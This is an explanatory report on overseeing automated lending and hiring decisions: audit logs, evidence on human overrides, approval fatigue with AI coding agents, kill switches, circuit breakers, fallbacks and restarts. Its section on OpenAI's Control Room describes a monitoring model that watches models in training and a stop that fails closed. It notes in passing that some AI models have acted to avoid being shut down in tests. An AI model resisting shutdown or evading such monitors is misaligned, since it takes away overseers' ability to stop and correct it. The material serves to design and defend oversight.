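The lender can limit these risks by storing names separately from decision data, recording who opens each file, and forbidding staff to use the records for marketing or new credit decisions. It also needs to set a date for deleting the records. It must keep records of approved loans at least until the loans' final outcomes are known, and the law sets minimum retention periods for some other records.

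If the lender keeps personal data in a separate store and puts only the digest in the append-only log, it can delete the data and the chain will still verify. Each file should also include a long random number that the lender deletes at the same time. Without one, somebody who knew most of an applicant's details could try every plausible income until the digest matched.

### Standards for AI logging

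Hash functions and Merkle trees are well established, but there is less agreement on what an AI log should contain. A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was under review in 2025. It sets out general requirements and an information model for recording events. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has been developing common names for items such as the model a program called and the tools an agent used. These names help engineers trace slow or failing requests, but they were not designed to record a lender's minimum score or the reason in a refusal letter. Kaul and colleagues list a shared format for their signed records as future work.

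A lender that buys its score from one company, its checks from another and its mailing service from a third may receive three logs with different field names and timestamps from different clocks. Its contracts can require all three companies to use the same number for each decision, to synchronise their clocks, to report a check that gave no result separately from one that passed, and to hand over the records if the contract ends.

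## Human override and how well people use it

A decision record can show that a loan officer reversed a refusal, but someone still has to work out whether the officer was right. The benefit of overrides depends on which cases people see, how long they have for each, and how well they judge them.

### Three ways to arrange review

The lender can have a person approve every decision before it takes effect. It can have people examine only the cases that a check has flagged. Or it can send every decision automatically and have a person review those that applicants appeal.

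Having a person approve every decision takes the most staff, about 133 reviewers if each case takes six minutes and each reviewer spends seven and a half hours a day on cases. Reviewing only the 585 decisions a day flagged by the check described earlier takes 58.5 hours, or about eight full-time reviewers, but nobody looks at the ten faulty decisions that the check misses.

Appeals usually need fewer reviewers because most people don't appeal, but errors affecting those people can go uncorrected. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. If one in ten of the 160 applicants wrongly refused because of the monthly-income fault appealed, reviewers would correct 16 cases. The other 144 refusals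 would stand unless a reviewer noticed the pattern and searched the records.

### Two reviewers instead of eight

Suppose the lender employs only two reviewers. Between them they have 15 hours a day for 585 cases, or about 92 seconds per case. That is long enough to read a summary, but not to phone an employer and confirm an income. If they spend six minutes on each case, they finish 150 a day and leave 435. After a five-day week, 2,175 applicants are waiting. A manager who watches only the backlog will prefer 92-second reviews, because the backlog doesn't show the mistakes made by rushing.

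Even unhurried reviewers can miss faulty decisions and reverse sound ones. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the faulty decisions they see and reverses 1% of the sound ones. As before, 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions are faulty, and 90 of those are among the 585 flagged decisions.

| | Reviewing all 10,000 | Reviewing the 585 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions corrected | 80 | 72 |
| Sound decisions wrongly reversed | 99 | 5 |
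| Faulty decisions after review | 119 | 33 |

Reviewing every decision leaves the lender with more faulty decisions than it had at the start, because a 1% error rate on 9,900 sound decisions adds 99 faulty ones. Reviewing only the flagged decisions removes two-thirds of the faults. Human review of every decision is therefore not necessarily safer than review of a few, and which is safer depends on error rates that few organisations measure.

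### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to earlier research surveyed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert. A loan officer might miss a forged payslip in an application that passed every automated check. In a commission error, a person follows the software's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The same officer might confirm a refusal based on an incorrect income figure, even though the application form shows the correct one.

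People also err in the opposite direction. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it.

Whether automation bias or algorithm aversion dominates seems to depend on the task. Most research on automation bias, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, deals with diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer at the time, as when a pilot looks for a fault. Most research on algorithm aversion deals with forecasts, such as next year's sales. A loan reviewer does both kinds of work. The reviewer can check a payslip to see whether an applicant earns $5,000 or $60,000, but nobody can yet know whether the applicant will repay.

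### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence in favour of override comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the family. If the model put a child at especially high risk of removal from home, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

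A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros incorrectly, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports to the hotline.

Workers sent investigators in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but in 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers sent investigators in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, and in about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among the investigated families in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

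Workers corrected only some of the errors. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families, and below the highest scores they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the fault was a milder test than a completely broken system would have been.

Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not test why the workers did so well. They and the county's staff suggest several reasons: the workers heard the call itself, could check the original records, which still had the correct figures, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score was introduced. Workers hired later, who have never made these decisions without a score, might not do as well.

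### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Two other studies of earlier tools found that overrides generally made results worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-graded applicant in the same pool.

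The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner. The median worker stayed 99 days, so the difference is about six days, but turnover was expensive because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations where the exception rate was average and by about 9% where it was one standard deviation higher.

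The managers may have been looking for something other than how long workers would stay, but exceptions were not associated with higher productivity among the roughly one-quarter of workers whose output the companies measured. Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants from the same pools and found that green and yellow applicants whom a manager first passed over for a red applicant and later hired stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant.

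The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers adjusted for local labour markets and for the quality of each pool, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases overall, 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

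A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them reoffend, even if the judge is just as good at identifying who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened had the algorithm released the 83% it rated safest. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

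On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar years of experience, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges detained many more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not measurably change.

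These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Allegheny County. The call workers could see facts that the software had got wrong. The managers and most of the judges were second-guessing forecasts, which is harder. All three were also simple scoring tools. A language model can read the whole file, so a reviewer may have less information that the model lacks, and its fluent explanations may be more persuasive than a number.

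### Following biased hiring advice

A recent experiment tested whether people would correct an AI system that favoured one racial group. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants saw either no advice or recommendations that the researchers had generated to show a set amount of bias. The analysis covers 1,526 such choices. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

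| Advice shown | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Never favoured white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, at a level the researchers based partly on the behaviour of real models, participants followed it almost exactly. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs after seeing advice that never favoured those candidates.

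Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that employers use in bias training. Their choices fitted racial stereotypes about 13% less. The overall effect was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. The approach merits further study but is not yet an established remedy.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real candidate lost a job. The four qualified candidates were also so similar that following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. But a biased tool does the most unnoticed harm in close decisions like these, because each choice looks defensible on its own. An employer can't assume that giving a recruiter the final say will remove a gap in selection rates.

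### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who work with AI agents may face dozens of approval requests a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic attributed this habit to "approval fatigue", which is similar to the alert fatigue described earlier.

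Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Plans come up less often than requests, and users know what they want from them, though some users may reject a plan because they want a change, not because they found a mistake.

Anthropic therefore ran a better test. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

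People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Having every tester review every command alongside the check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that the check flagged as uncertain, but the study didn't test that.

The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than programmers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it made the automated check the default a week later. It reports a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. The test with planted commands is stronger evidence,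 and it suggests that asking a person to approve every step of an agent's work provides little protection.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. He reviewed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms and found three approaches, each with its own weakness:

- Some rules restrict decisions made "solely" by software. An agency can avoid them by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes.
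- Others stress that staff may use their discretion. Green cites evidence that people often use it badly. Judges, for example, have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
- Others require "meaningful" oversight, but none of the documents defines it. They suggest that reviewers should have authority to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the evidence themselves. Green finds that authority and explanations don't reliably improve decisions, and that people rarely manage to weigh the evidence independently.

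Such rules cause harm when the public's belief that a person will catch errors lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for instance, the state's supreme court accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the decision, not on the officials who chose the system. The lender with two reviewers could truthfully tell a regulator that a person examines every flagged case, then discipline a reviewer for missing a fault in a 92-second review.

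One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. He mentions the Allegheny County study but gives more weight to the many studies with poor results. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Allegheny study, arguing that because every system will sometimes fail, designers should make failures easier for people to notice.

Other researchers have studied the conditions under which oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the premise that oversight has to improve something and is not an end in itself. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises research that groups the conditions by whether they concern the system's design, the person overseeing it or the setting in which that person works. This reply to Green's argument accepts much of it, because a law that only requires a person to be present guarantees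 none of these conditions.

Human oversight can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) cites dignity, legitimacy and accountability, while conceding that people often perform oversight poorly. An applicant may reasonably want to explain a missed payment to someone who can understand it. Being heard has value even if the average decision gets no better, but only if the listener can change the outcome. Otherwise it provides the false reassurance that Green describes.

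The bail study suggests a compromise in which only the best judges could override freely. But Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could identify which judges they were, even with hundreds of cases per judge. A lender would have the same difficulty with its loan officers. Green's objection is therefore strongest where an organisation relies on its reviewers without measuring whether they catch errors.

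### Token review in British recruitment

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to distinguish real review from a "token gesture" in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, reviewers should examine each decision before it applies to the person, take account of the data behind it, and have the authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's limits, and the organisation should record what they did. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

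By this standard, two of the lender's three arrangements leave most decisions fully automated. Under the draft, occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The same reasoning applies to the 9,415 decisions a day that go unreviewed when staff look only at flagged ones. An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so it doesn't count as involvement in making it.

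The ICO also examined how employers use recruitment software. Most employers said that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice the tools were often making them. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person confirmed them. A recruiter who reads every candidate's answers and CV before deciding would meet the standard. Rejected candidates may therefore miss out on the real review that successful candidates in the same hiring round receive, even though they need it more.

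The ICO's criteria are more specific than the policies Green criticised, but they describe how people should review decisions, not how well they do it. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, even though they could change any recommendation, had training in the scoring system and received a report on each defendant before deciding.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs authority to change the result, but that authority is not enough, since the managers and judges who did worse than their tools had it. People may also not feel free to use the authority they formally have. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the idea that advice changes how risky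 a decision is for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

More public scrutiny doesn't improve how well people use overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

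The best-supported way to improve human overrides is to give reviewers information that the model lacked. Such information is the most likely explanation for the call workers' success and for the gap between good and bad judges, though neither study varied it deliberately. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions did not improve the average diagnosis unless the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. For the lender, this means giving reviewers the payslip, the application form and a way to phone the applicant, not just the score and a list of reasons. Explanations of the score are a poor substitute, since Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

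The evidence on time is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to overreliance, but none of the studies of real decisions described here gave some reviewers more time than others. Anthropic's testers got worse the more requests they had already seen, which suggests that repetition matters as well as haste. Shorter shifts or fewer flags might help more than extra minutes per case.

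A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the score, which makes it harder to adopt the software's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs that made people stop and think, in an online experiment about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through months of loan reviews. Reviewers who see only flagged cases know from the start that the software suspects a problem, so the lender would have to mix in some unflagged ones.

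Planted test cases can measure how well reviewers catch faults. The lender could add ten invented applications with known faults to each day's 585 flags, which would take one hour to review, and make sure that no letter or payment could result from them. After 20 working days it would have 200 results. If reviewers had caught 160, their detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the whole team, but not any one of its eight members. Each would have seen only about 25 test cases, so their individual rates would be uncertain by about 16 points.

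The lender also needs to plant cases in which the decision is sound, or reviewers could score perfectly by reversing every decision. The invented applications have to look ordinary, since a reviewer who learns to recognise them will take care only with those. Anthropic's study shows that planted cases can expose poor review, but it did not test whether people review better when they know that such cases exist. An organisation could test this by telling half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' results.

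## Kill switches: what to stop, who stops it and what happens next

Reviewers correct one case at a time. The monthly-income fault at the lender produced 160 wrong refusals in 40 minutes, or four a minute. Eight reviewers who take six minutes per case can't keep up. Staff have to stop the software itself, and decide how much of it to stop and what to do for applicants still waiting for an answer.

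### Four levels of stopping

| What stops | Example | Who usually holds the switch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of decision | All loan refusals | The manager of that service | The same fault may also affect approvals |
| One version of a model | Repayment model 4.2 | The team that runs the model | It doesn't help if the fault is in the data |
| One organisation's system | All the lender's automated decisions | A senior member of staff on duty | Sound decisions stop too |
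| One supplier's model everywhere | A language model that many employers' recruiting agents use | The supplier | Customers who had no fault lose the model as well |

Stopping only the faulty part does the least damage, but staff rarely know which part that is in the first few minutes. If the lender blamed model 4.2 and went back to 4.1, the older model would read the same monthly incomes and refuse many of the same people. A lender is usually safer stopping everything, then restarting each part once staff have found it sound.

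Whoever is on duty when a fault appears needs the power to stop the system. If only the head of lending can stop it, a fault on a Friday evening will continue until someone reaches that person. Toyota lets any assembly-line worker pull a cord that calls a supervisor, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem in time. A lender could let any of a dozen trained employees stop the system but require two managers to restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

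An employer that buys its recruiting software may not be able to shut off the model inside it. Some companies already ask AI suppliers for that power in their contracts, according to the trade publication TechTarget. Without it, the employer can still block the software's output if it has built its own gate. If the supplier has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't stop every copy either, because other people can run the model on their own machines.

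A supplier or government may also stop a model for reasons unrelated to hiring or lending. The US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to a 2026 press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. An employer whose recruiting agent depended on either model would have needed a replacement immediately.

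### How many wrong decisions get through

The number of wrong decisions before a stop takes effect is

decisions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until the system halts.

A system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets 10% of them wrong makes 500 wrong decisions in five hours. If it halts after six minutes, it makes 10.

Staff must notice the fault, decide to stop the system and then stop it, and each step takes time. Suppose the lender's staff spent 35 of the 40 minutes noticing the pattern, four deciding what to do and one halting the system. At four wrong refusals a minute, an instant switch would have prevented only four of the 160, while noticing the fault in half the time would have prevented 70.

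Trading firms have had the same trouble. Citigroup took about half an hour to stop its repeated orders in May 2021, and Knight Capital had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. EU rules require trading firms to have a kill function, which cancels unfilled orders but can't reverse completed trades, such as the sales Citigroup had already made from its mistaken basket in 2022.

Organisations can take far longer to decide to stop a system than to notice that it is failing. In 2016 the Australian government greatly expanded a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Its software often averaged a person's annual income over the year and assumed they had earned that amount each fortnight, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money. By January 2017 newspapers were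 reporting wrong debts, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. It had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. A faster kill switch wouldn't have helped, because the people who could have used it chose not to stop the system for almost three years.

### Manual stops, automatic stops and renewals

A person can stop a system in response to a warning sign nobody planned for, such as a run of phone calls from puzzled applicants. But people are slow, and they may hesitate to halt a business on weak evidence. One remedy is to set a deadline after which the system stops unless someone has shown that it is safe. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for its research. Staff halt a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert about it is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’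 Cyber Threshold*. With the same deadline, the lender would still issue 120 wrong refusals before its system stopped.

An automatic stop acts when a measure passes a limit. The lender normally refuses 40% of applications, but during the fault it refused 430 of about 670, or 64%. Suppose the software counts refusals in each block of 100 applications, six minutes' worth, and halts if there are 60 or more. During the fault, it would have about a five-in-six chance of halting after the first block, with 24 wrong refusals instead of 160. If applications were independent, chance alone would cause about one false halt a year. The real number would be higher because the mix of applicants varies. For example, many people whom the lender would rightly refuse might apply on the Monday after a large factory closes.

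A third kind of switch halts the system unless something keeps renewing its permission to run. Train drivers have long had to hold down a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when released. Many exchanges offer a similar service, cancelling a trading firm's open orders if its connection drops. The lender's gate could block everything unless the monitoring software had reported within the past minute. If that software crashed, the lender would make at most about 17 more decisions before stopping.

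Unlike the other two methods, renewal works even if the person or program watching the system is missing. It doesn't show that the watcher is effective, since a monitoring program can report on time while measuring the wrong thing. If a person has to renew the permission every hour, they may start doing it out of habit, as can happen with approving an AI agent's requests, and an absence of more than an hour could halt the business.

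### Why lenders and employers often notice late

An automatic stop needs a signal that appears within minutes of the fault. Traders have one, because they can compare each order with the customer's instructions and add up their positions after every trade. The lender above had only an indirect signal, the refusal rate, which changed because the fault was large and pushed nearly every affected applicant in the same direction. A fault that wrongly refused 100 people and wrongly approved 100 others would leave the refusal rate unchanged.

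Loan repayment is the direct signal, but it arrives about two years too late. Employers wait months to see how a new employee performs and rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. In either case, stopping the system in a second instead of an hour would change almost nothing.

Lenders and employers can still set their systems to stop automatically when the software appears to be malfunctioning, for example when data is missing, a file format has changed or a check keeps timing out. At the lender, the income comparison had stopped returning results. A rule that halted the system after ten consecutive timeouts would have stopped it in under a minute, without anyone having to judge whether any refusal was wrong. Harms that appear more slowly need a person with the authority to act on weekly or monthly figures.

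### OpenAI's 35-second stop

In November 2026 the company announced a central system for stopping its research jobs. As OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
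2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly remembers earlier permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against reusing old checks in this way in 1975, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. The design fails closed, so if Control Room crashes, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs get no output until it is working again. In controlled tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, so it makes sense that the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

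At the lender's pace, a system makes about ten decisions in 35 seconds, and about one of them is wrong if the error rate is 10%. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second would send 35,000 in that time. The 35 seconds don't include the time before anyone decides to stop the system, which can be the weak point. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop.

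Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. It doesn't cover the models that customers use, so an employer can't rely on it to stop a recruiting agent. OpenAI has separate shutdown procedures for those models.

### When a market can see the halt coming

Stock markets have the longest record of automatic stops. A circuit breaker halts trading across a whole market after prices move by a set amount, to give investors time to think and find buyers. Unlike a kill switch for faulty software, it may interrupt sound trades.

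China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If the index moved by 7%, trading stopped for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. The fall reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

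The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which people who fear being unable to sell later hurry to sell now and push the price towards the limit. Economists had described this possibility well before 2016. Hui Chen and colleagues later modelled it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit, especially once they are near it.

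The speed of the falls in China fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire within days. The limits were also unusually close together. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market, which gave people a strong reason to sell during the pause.

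American limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 share index fell far enough to reach the 7% limit on four days. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed, and the index did not reach the 13% limit that day. A working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

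Very short stops can also work. During the sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule paused trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for several more minutes, some to as little as a cent.

The evidence therefore supports automatic halts with well-spaced limits, but it gives reason to worry that people will rush to act before a limit they can see. Loan applicants can't see the lender's refusal count, so they won't rush to apply before it reaches the limit. A broker who earns a commission on each loan might rush to submit applications if staff announced at noon that the system would stop at 2 p.m.

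### The Bank of England and AI traders

A firm's own kill switch may not help if many firms' AI agents react in the same way. Each agent could sell for a sensible reason and stay within its firm's limits, yet together they could cause a crash. This resembles the pricing problem described earlier, where no single company could see the harm.

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations, partly to study herding, which happens when traders copy or mirror one another. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and an international research group to find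 out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

Breeden suggests in the speech that this work could also examine safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank has not formally proposed such a switch. She adds that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. A market-wide halt for AI traders would also have the problem seen in China, because agents could learn to sell before it began.

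### After the stop

When the lender halts its system at 11:40, staff can hold unscored applications and unsent letters. An approved loan that the lender hasn't paid out is harder to hold, because the customer may already have agreed to buy a car. A loan officer could confirm the customer's income by phone and release the money the same day.

Stopping an AI agent can leave a task half done. If someone stops the recruiting agent after it has cancelled an applicant's interview but before it has booked another, the applicant has no interview. The employer should either let short tasks finish or give staff a list of the unfinished ones. Stopping the language model may also leave other programs running, such as one that sends emails the agent has already scheduled.

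Next, the lender needs to deal with the refusal letters it has already sent. Finding and rerunning the 430 refusals may take days, but the lender can write to all 430 people that afternoon to say it is reviewing their cases. The letter shouldn't promise a loan, because 270 of them will still be refused. It may still keep some of the other 160 from signing a more expensive agreement in the meantime. Those who have already signed one may need compensation as well as a new decision.

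Meanwhile, 1,000 new applications arrive each hour and eight reviewers can decide only 80 of them, so 1,840 people are waiting after a two-hour stop. The fallback might be an older model, a short list of fixed rules, or a message telling applicants when to expect an answer. It must not have the same fault, which rules out any model that uses income data from the same supplier. Staff can also deal with the most urgent cases first if the form asks applicants when they need the money.

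Some fallbacks need another organisation. Breeden asks whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022. Breeden raises this in a speech as a defence against cyberattacks, but a bank that had to stop its own software could use the same arrangement.

### When stopping does more harm than the fault

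Suppose the lender's staff know that 10% of decisions are wrong but can't tell which. Under the earlier rule for holding a single decision, the lender should stop, because 10% is above its 2% threshold.

Now suppose the software pays benefits. A late payment might cost the average recipient $300 in missed rent, penalty fees and borrowing, compared with $20 for a delayed loan decision. If a wrong payment costs $980, the same as a faulty loan decision, the threshold rises to 300/1,280, or about 23%. With 10% of payments wrong, the office would do less harm by paying everyone and correcting the mistakes afterwards. The cost of delay also depends on its length, since most recipients could manage a wait of an hour but not two weeks.

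For payroll and benefits, repeating the last correct payment is often a good fallback. Some people will get too much or too little, but nobody will go unpaid. The office has to prepare for this by keeping the last payment file where the faulty system can't change it and arranging for the bank to accept it.

Canada's government had no fallback when its new payroll program failed. In 2016 it moved its employees to the program, Phoenix, which paid many of them too much, too little or nothing. By then the government had cut about 1,200 jobs for staff who handled pay and was retiring the old system, so it couldn't simply switch Phoenix off. In June 2017 more than 150,000 employees had pay problems waiting to be fixed, according to Canada's Auditor General. Phoenix was ordinary payroll software, but an organisation that dismisses its loan officers or recruiters after installing an AI system couldn't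 simply switch that system off either.

### Restarting

A system is ready to restart when staff know the cause, have corrected it, and have rerun the recorded cases and got the right results. Someone who didn't write the correction should approve the restart. If the cause is still unknown, the lender could restart only the decisions it can check by other means, such as approvals where a payslip confirms the income.

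Changes that queue up during a pause can cause harm when they are released. An OpenAI write-up describes an outage that began after an automatic breaker paused some of the scheduling that shares out computing capacity among its models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, the changes all ran at once and took many model servers out of service together. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

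The lender's 1,840 waiting applications could cause similar trouble. Some applicants will have applied twice, some will have borrowed elsewhere, and some credit reports will have changed. The software should check each application again before deciding it, and the lender should release the queue in small batches. It could start with 50 applications that a person also reads, then release 500, and stop again if the refusal rate is unusual.

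OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods after finding behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It then restored limited access, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. Limiting access means that any remaining fault affects fewer people, but it also provides fewer cases in which to find the fault. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a trial of 50 decisions has about a 5% chance of including it.

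### Why drills matter

A switch that nobody has used may not work. On 8 December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of a staffing company, J-Com, for 610,000 yen, but instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. Mizuho tried to cancel the order within about two minutes, but a defect in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's software blocked the cancellation. The firm lost about 40 billion yen, roughly $340 million at the time. A court later held the exchange partly liable because it had not halted trading in the share.

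Mizuho had noticed and decided quickly, and it failed only at the last step, on a system it didn't control. A drill therefore has to include suppliers and every route by which decisions are sent out. The lender could plant a fault in a copy of its system, or in live test cases that can't reach a customer, and time each stage until the last letter stops. It should hold some drills at night and without the engineer who built the switch. Staff also need to practise the fallback of assessing loans by hand, or they may be unable to work through the list of 1,840 waiting applicants.

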